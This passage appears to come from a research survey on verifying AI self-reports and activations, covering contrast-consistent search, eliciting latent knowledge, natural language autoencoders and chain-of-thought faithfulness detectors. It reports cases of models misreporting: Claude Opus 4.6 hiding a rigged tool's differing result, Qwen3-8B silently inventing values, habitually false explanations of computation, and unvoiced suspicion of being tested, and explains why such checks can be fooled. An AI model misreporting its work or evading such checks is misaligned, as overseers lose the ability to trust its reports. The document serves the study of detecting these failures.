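A detector for doctored photographs shows how well a learned relation can work and how it fails. When someone pastes a car from one photograph into another, the result may look convincing, but the two parts usually come from different cameras with different settings. In *Fighting Fake News*, Huh and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect such differences using only undoctored photographs.

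They used the metadata that a camera writes into each image file, such as camera model, focal length and image size. From 400,000 Flickr photographs, they took pairs of small square patches, each patch from a different photograph. A neural network learned to predict, for each of 80 metadata entries, whether the two patches had the same value. Two random photographs rarely share a camera model, so the researchers chose pairs such that half shared the value in question and half did not. They also blurred, resized or recompressed patches and trained the network to predict whether both had undergone the same treatment, which added three predictions for a total of 83.

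A second small network learned to combine the 83 predictions into one consistency score, the probability that both patches came from the same photograph. To examine a new picture, the detector cuts it into several hundred overlapping patches and scores every pair. In a spliced picture, patches from the pasted region are consistent with one another but not with the rest, so the region shows up on a map of the scores. The detector doesn't need the suspect picture's metadata, which a forger could have removed.

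Huh and colleagues compared this detector with two others. One learned directly, without using metadata, whether two patches came from the same photograph. The other learned from doctored pictures with the altered areas marked. The table gives each detector's average precision at ranking doctored pictures above genuine ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Trained on metadata | Trained on same or different photograph | Trained on doctored pictures |
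|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (simple splices) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Carvalho (retouched splices) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Realistic Tampering (several kinds of edit) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The detector trained without forgeries did far better on the first two sets than the one trained with them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second detector was trained on only a few hundred pictures. But forgeries are scarce and varied in practice too, as are confirmed cases of a model misdescribing its computation.

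The detector trained to judge whether two patches came from the same photograph had the simpler training task, and it did worse on every set. Huh and colleagues suspect that it learned to compare colours, which is enough to tell most training pairs apart because two random photographs usually differ in colour. But a forger will have matched the colours of the pasted region to its surroundings.

A classifier trained on shuffled self-reports could take the same kind of shortcut. If most mismatched pairs combine "I carried the 1" with an activation from a conversation about gardening, the classifier can tell them apart from matched pairs just by comparing topics. It would then accept any explanation of an addition that mentions arithmetic. To prevent this, researchers can train on hard negatives, which are mismatched pairs that differ from a matched pair in a single detail. For example, they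 can pair an activation from 36 + 59 with "I am adding a 6 to an 8". To reject that pair, the classifier has to learn how the activation represents the digits.

The metadata detector missed very small pasted regions and wrongly flagged overexposed skies, where the pixels are almost uniformly white and contain no trace of the camera. It also had trouble with copy-move forgeries, in which someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture. Both parts come from the same camera, so their metadata agree even though the picture has been altered. The detector can find the forgery only if the copied part has been processed differently. Similarly, a mood rating and a probe that draw on the same activation may agree without either reflecting the mood during the conversation.

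Photographic forensics now also has to detect AI edits, which often leave weaker traces and less stable boundaries than conventional edits, according to *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026). *PromptForge-350k* (2026) reports that forensic methods lag well behind the editing tools because they depend heavily on splicing traces, sensor noise and compression errors. In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recent detectors on a collection of 115,013 altered pictures. The detectors did better on splices and copy-move forgeries than on erased objects and AI edits. A detector trained on one kind of forgery and tested on another mostly missed the altered areas rather than raising false alarms. A learned check on self-reports could likewise miss kinds of false report that were absent from its training.

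Similar methods now compare video with sound, or camera images with readings from other sensors. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that random mismatched pairs can substitute effectively for real anomalies. It also describes two weaknesses relevant to self-reports. Methods that compare the overall meaning of two views can miss a small local conflict, and any method that learns what is normal becomes biased if its supposedly normal examples include abnormal ones.

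### Fixing the relation and searching for the feature

In contrast-consistent search, the researcher specifies the relation in advance instead of learning it, and the program searches the activations for something that obeys it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when it writes something false. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one, and that few other properties obey this rule.

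They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activation for each. From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the average "Yes" activation, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe would not simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe that turns an activation into a probability p. For a question with a "Yes" text x⁺ and a "No" text x⁻, the training penalty is

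[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term shrinks as one of the probabilities approaches zero. The penalty doesn't use the correct answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the ends leaves the penalty almost unchanged.

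Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes answered 71.2 per cent correctly. The models' own outputs, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. In one model, UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, which suggested that it had found something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

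*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the rule does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. If a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the penalty is [h − h]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score without using any information about cats or mammals.

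This proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word perfectly.

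In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. When the researchers described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion in each case, almost half of the probes still learned her view on the topic. They conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be the model's knowledge.

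Newer methods have not solved this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a successor that searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and help predict one another. It did no better than chance at finding a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, because models do not associate the sun with a poem's quality. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on true and false public statements that leaned politically one way or the other. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning rather than by truth.

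Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct examples in training and mixed in questions with no definite answer. No method performed reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. Collections of self-reports could well have all three problems. They contain prominent features besides truth, such as politeness. False reports may be rare, and some questions about a model's states may have no definite answer.

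A learned consistency relation has a related difficulty. The researcher has fixed the two views, but many rules may separate the matched pairs from the mismatched ones, and training can produce whichever rule is easiest to learn.

### When the model habitually misreports

Suppose that a tenth of the training questions are additions. The model always explains them by saying that it carried the 1, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59, and it never gives this explanation for anything else. Suppose further that it always adds by the two parallel pathways. The combination of an addition activation and the carrying explanation then makes up a tenth of the matched pairs, and a tenth of a tenth of the shuffled ones. The ideal score is

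ln [ 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) ] = ln 10 = +2.3

The false explanation easily passes the classifier's check. The training pairs never include a correct account of the two pathways, so the classifier hasn't learned to give one a high score. Training on more pairs of the same kind would only make the classifier more confident.

A model that always gives the same report causes a different problem. In a simplified version of Ferrara's pain experiment, researchers could steer a model in half of the trials and find that it always reports that nothing has changed. This report would score ln [0.5 / (0.5 × 1)] = 0 whether or not they had steered the model, so true and false reports would get the same score. If the model instead reported a change in one steered trial in ten, a false "nothing has changed" would score −0.05 and a true one +0.05, a difference so small that the classifier would barely distinguish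 them.

Random mistakes are less harmful, because they follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. Even when 40 per cent of the items were random mismatches created by swapping, Iwata and Yamada's method filled in missing measurements more accurately than a one-cause model on ten of the 11 datasets, and as accurately on the other. Habitual misreports do follow a pattern, and the pairs alone don't distinguish it from the pattern true reports would make.

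The photograph detector avoided this problem because a camera automatically records its model and focal length when it takes a picture. Researchers can do something similar for self-reports by creating the state and writing the correct report to go with it. Router logs, steering and randomly drawn preferences make this possible. These methods cover only states that researchers know how to log or produce, but people most want to check reports about states they can't log or produce.

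### Why checkable cases do not settle the rest

A check that works on every case with a known answer might still fail on cases where the answer is unknown. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a thief replacing the diamond with a fake, or tampering with the camera, while the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft.

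The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the system's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for simple situations they fully understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator puts into words what the system represents about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer in every situation that people understand, so they receive the same training penalty there. When the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it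 is safe. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator receives a lower penalty because it reproduces those mistakes.

Harder training cases help only up to a point. One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That second reporter would still give wrong answers when a trick depends on something no person understands.

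The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating the system's own understanding is the most natural way to answer, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a formal version of the argument for ideal agents, which perform as well as possible in every situation. If the feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent will give the answers its evaluator would accept instead of the ones it believes. If the feedback is perfect in training but would be wrong elsewhere, the agent may or may not be honest, and no method that judges agents only by their behaviour can guarantee honesty.

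A consistency check reads activations, so it has access to more than behaviour. But researchers train it on labelled cases and judge it by its answers to them. It could learn to predict whether a report matches the computation, or whether a person who saw the question and the answer would believe the report. These two rules give the same answer whenever the truth is what a person would expect.

Examples such as 36 + 59, where the believable explanation is wrong, separate the two rules, but they are scarce because tracing a computation often fails. Steering can produce many more. When researchers add a pain direction while a model works on a neutral task, a person reading the task cannot tell, so a check that gets these cases right must be using the activations. But the check may have learned to recognise the added vector, which is absent when a similar state arises without steering.

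## Translating activations into text and back as a consistency test

Researchers have few labelled examples of the states they most want to check, such as a model's unstated plan or suspicion. Natural language autoencoders do not need such labels. An autoencoder turns its input into a code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

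Being able to rebuild an activation from a description does not show that the description is true. In experiments so far, a description reliably shows which activation it came from and often gets the general topic right, but many of its individual claims are false, and the rebuilt activation gives little sign of which ones.

### How the training works

The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it writes four or five short passages about that activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. These passages are its only information about the original text, and a learned conversion turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation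 to length 1, so the estimate has to match the original activation's direction but not its size.

Untrained copies cannot do this. The verbalizer has never been given an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about the activation.

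The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The fraction is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. After the warm start it is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions. Each description z earns the reward

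reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, so it keeps adapting to the verbalizer's wording. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its style after the warm start. The starting style matters, because in some early runs without a warm start the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions still improved. By the end of training, the autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

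Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

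### Comparing a report with the verbalizer's text

The simplest way to check a report is to compare it with the verbalizer's descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

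According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that answer when it replied. The descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than planning to deceive.

They checked part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and its output depended more on this early answer than on the tool's result. This supports the account of where 491 came from. The graph does not test whether the model registered a discrepancy, which is the part of the account that bears most on honesty.

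Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a similar test in which they know when the model has made something up. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, 62 clerical tasks that were missing information needed to complete them. They kept the cases in which it reliably invented the missing value without saying so. A judge model then looked for signs of invention in the verbalizer's text, such as the phrase "mock license records". On transcripts without inventions, the judge raised a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare autoencoders.

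### Passing a report through the reconstructor

A report can also go straight into the reconstructor. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores a text by the cosine of the angle between its reconstruction and the real activation:

score = cos(R(text), h)

A bare self-report such as "I carried the 1" would probably score badly even if it were true, because it leaves out most of what the activation represents and looks nothing like the descriptions the reconstructor trained on. It is fairer to put the claim into a full description, put a competing claim into a copy as a hard negative, and check which version the reconstructor maps closer to the original activation.

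The reconstructor also makes it possible to steer a model by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction Δ. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

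h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the edit. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were incoherent.

Replacing the whole activation in Opus 4.6 with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, where it was made at a layer that earlier work had linked to the model's planning. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a description, because the researchers may have edited the wrong layer or used a poor reconstruction.

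### Telling activations apart and telling true from false

Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor can identify a true description. The experiment used activations from near the end of 40 real chatbot conversations and a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each activation, the reconstructor scored the verbalizer's own description and eight alternatives.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the activation's own description won all 320 comparisons. In a harder version, the reconstructor matched descriptions to the correct one of 40 activations 95 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. A summary of the conversation might be enough to pass both tests, even if it gave no insight into the model's reasoning.

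Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite each description so that it contained a false claim. For one conversation, the rewriter changed a user's interest in "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance and left the other eight claims alone. At this setting, a judge model removed about half of the rewrites because they had not really changed the meaning. That left usable alternatives for 35 conversations.

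The original description beat these hard negatives only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so the true rate could be no better than guessing. Changing two or four claims didn't clearly raise the rate.

The geometry explains most of this failure. The reconstruction of an unedited description already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error c would satisfy

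cos c = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives c ≈ 22.06°. The edit would increase the error by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim.

| Text passed through the reconstructor | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Description with one claim made false | 0.06° |
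| Description with one word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |

Rewording a description without changing its meaning therefore worsens the reconstruction far more than making one of its claims false. A test of truth should respond more to the false claim. The test may still be weakly sensitive to truth. The original description gave a better reconstruction than a version with a false claim 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.0 to 50.9 per cent for six kinds of mechanical word swap, which changed a word without deliberately falsifying a claim. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

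These results come from one autoencoder, trained once, for a fairly small model. All the false claims were about what the conversation contained, which anyone could check by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model was planning or why it answered as it did, and the reconstructor might be better or worse at recognising false ones of that kind.

Denamganaï also assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. A judge model compared each claim from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with the source text and found 92.6 per cent contradicted or unsupported. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour the original.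 If so, the 60.2 per cent is a poor measure of how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. The method would still be no more useful, because a false original gives no sound basis for rejecting a report that contradicts it.

Lek and colleagues used hard negatives in another way. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but give different answers to the question of who lent the book. The researchers had the verbalizer describe an activation from each of two such texts, and gave a judge model only the descriptions. Their score was

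separation = ln [ p(correct answer | right description) / p(correct answer | description of the near-twin) ]

A description that says only that someone lent a book would score zero. During reinforcement learning, the separation rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 in three open models. By the end of training, the right description typically made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable as the near-twin's description did. Descriptions can therefore contain specific information that helps a reader. But this test compares descriptions of different activations, while checking a report requires choosing between two descriptions of the same activation.

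### How false descriptions can rebuild an activation

Denamganaï recounts an experiment that shows how little the reconstruction score depends on whether the descriptions are true. Researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the descriptions used for the warm start. One received Claude's normal guesses about each text, while the other received descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

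| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true of the text at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started with false claims initially explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for the normal autoencoder. Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap, even though more than 99 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims remained false. In the normal autoencoder, the same training improved the reconstructions but made the claims less accurate.

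One possible explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Even when instructed to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder warm-started on only the final passage of each normal description, which is about the last token, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If a verbalizer wrote "wine" whenever a text was about beer, the reconstructor would learn to turn "wine" into the activation for beer. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the verbalizer's description was false every time. A classifier trained on habitual misreports has the same problem.

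Training does remove content that doesn't help the reconstructor. In a companion experiment, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it only took up space. A false claim that varies with the activation does help the reconstructor, so the reward gives the verbalizer no reason to drop it.

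These results come from one small model and a small training set, and a language model judged which claims were true. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. About 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details were true of the text. Yet it explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders, so a better reconstruction score does not always mean a more truthful autoencoder.

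#### What the reconstruction depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder one at a time and measured how much each change worsened the reconstruction. Only about 2 per cent of the changes had a noticeable effect. The method misses some real effects. In a control test, it recovered a topic only 28 per cent of the time when the activation did contain it. But probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so many of the details were probably not in the activations at all. A reconstructor can't tell whether "trademark" or "copyright" is right if the activation doesn't distinguish them.

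Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

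Full-sized autoencoders show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that replacing a description with an outside model's paraphrase typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as replacing it with a description of another conversation. However, about one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25 per cent as far, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

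#### What the reward cannot detect

Lek and colleagues prove that the reward overlooks some true information even when the reconstructor is perfect. Because activations and reconstructions have length 1, the squared distance between an activation h and a reconstruction u is 2 − 2h·u. Many activations may fit the same description. If their average is μ, the average error is 2 − 2μ·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

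smallest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible reward therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. These directions average to zero, so the smallest error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no additional reward for a true and informative statement.

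Lek and colleagues found that descriptions got worse as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults into one index, which rose with the variance explained during the training of three open models (correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the errors were measured. Lek and colleagues' judge also counted any claim that the source text did not support, which would include a correct statement about a rhyme the model was planning.

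### Identifying a state is not describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself and would remain even with better training. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, while the second describes what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

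Their argument applies to self-reports. Suppose a model's computation is described as "adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1". The words "adding 36 and 59" would probably be enough to bring the reconstruction close to the activation at the equals sign. Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong about "by carrying the 1", but the reconstruction score may not reflect that error. An intervention could expose it, because changing the model's activations would lead to different answers depending on whether the model carries the 1 or uses two parallel pathways.

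This argument is compatible with the rabbit edit, in which changing a word in the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the reconstruction, but point out that their effect on the score depends only on where they move it. The researchers learned what the state does from a separate test, in which they steered the model and watched the result.

In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number while its system prompt rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.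 Šekrst and Geld similarly reply that the added vector may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Reading for themes and checking by other means

The developers do not treat the reconstruction score as proof. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming important findings with another method. In their own tests, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

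This approach has led to discoveries, including one about a model's training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

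A claim about an unspoken belief is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, although on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. In transcripts of people using Anthropic's coding tool, the rate was 4 per cent. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and less common when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce them.

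Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to all three changes in the same way, so the experiments do not establish that the state is a belief about being tested. This seriously limits the developers' approach, because independent confirmation is easiest to obtain for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals and deception, where people most need it.

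Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the words that identify a state from the words that say what it does, and treating any claim about what it does as a hypothesis until it passes a test. A researcher would edit the claim and pass both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This is a sensible use of the reconstructor, but the rabbit edit failed about half the time even in a case chosen to illustrate the method, so a failed prediction would be much weaker evidence against a claim than a successful one would be for it.

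### Attempts at repair

Because a check has to tell true descriptions from false ones, Denamganaï proposes training autoencoders to score a true description above alternatives that differ in one claim, as well as to rebuild the activation. This is the same approach as training a classifier on hard negatives, and it needs examples already known to be true or false. Nobody has yet reported whether it works. Denamganaï also found that a small probe trained on the reconstructor's output could tell original descriptions from altered ones 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for the cosine score. But the alterations changed the wording and kept the meaning, so the probe may not help with false claims.

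Another approach rewards accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations, rewarding correct, specific claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, it described an announcement from a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably in a university setting.

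Even the short version has a drawback for checking self-reports. It made the descriptions more reliable about the text but less sensitive to states that the text does not reveal. The judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. After the extra training, the verbalizer was less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had planted by steering.

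*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the recovered text. The first model generates several attempts for each activation and is trained to prefer those that preserve the gist, the details and the correct names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the score on questions about the gist to 62.5 per cent, compared with 45.4 for the best earlier method, but the same model's share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent. The texts were at most 64 tokens long. The method is designed to recover the input behind an activation, so it offers no direct way to check what the model did with that input.

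Lek and colleagues change the reward so that it no longer depends only on an average. Their reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy activation might lie about halfway between right and up. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can estimate the activation better and the verbalizer earns a reward for the word. In three open models, this version kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. The verbalizer still earns a reward for whatever helps predict the activation, which Lek and colleagues acknowledge can include unsupported wording.

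Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but the verbalizer only learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised the score. Dingeto then changed the model under study by adding a task to its training on ordinary text. The task requires the model's activations to preserve chosen facts, such as which of 64 selected words appeared recently, in a form that a simple probe can read. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a new probe ranked true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time after this training, compared with 82 per cent without the added task.

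Dingeto also tested the probe against deliberate deception, replacing true words in descriptions with the false ones that worsened the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the usual penalty for a false word. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95 per cent of the time in the specially trained model, but only 51 per cent in the ordinary one.

The protection covers only the facts that developers choose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better in the specially trained model than in the ordinary one. Developers also have to include the extra task in the model's training and keep it there, because without it the chosen facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training. Changing the activation where the model stored these facts barely affected its behaviour, so the probe can confirm that the model holds a piece of information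 without showing that the model uses it.

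## Training detectors on explanations labelled faithful or unfaithful

Researchers can also train a detector on explanations labelled faithful or unfaithful. They record a model's activations on each explanation and train a classifier to predict the label from them. Most of these explanations are chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A chain of thought is faithful if it states what led to the answer.

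Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained and tested a detector of this kind, called VERITAS, on two labelled collections. BonaFide (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2026) contains answers that follow a misleading hint. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains answers to questions about algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biology. VERITAS predicts the labels in both collections better than earlier methods, but it is doubtful how well the labels record what led the models to their answers.

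### The Jacobian lens

VERITAS describes activations in terms of words, using the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. A language model normally multiplies only its final-layer activation by a matrix of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers, as if every layer encoded information in the same way. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers.

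The Jacobian lens first estimates how an earlier activation will affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose that raising one number in an activation by 0.1 raises some number in the final layer by 0.02. The entry for that pair of numbers is then 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. An activation can affect later tokens as well as its own, so the calculation adds up the effects on all of them and averages the result over many texts:

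J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of [ Σ ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ], summed over all t′ ≥ t

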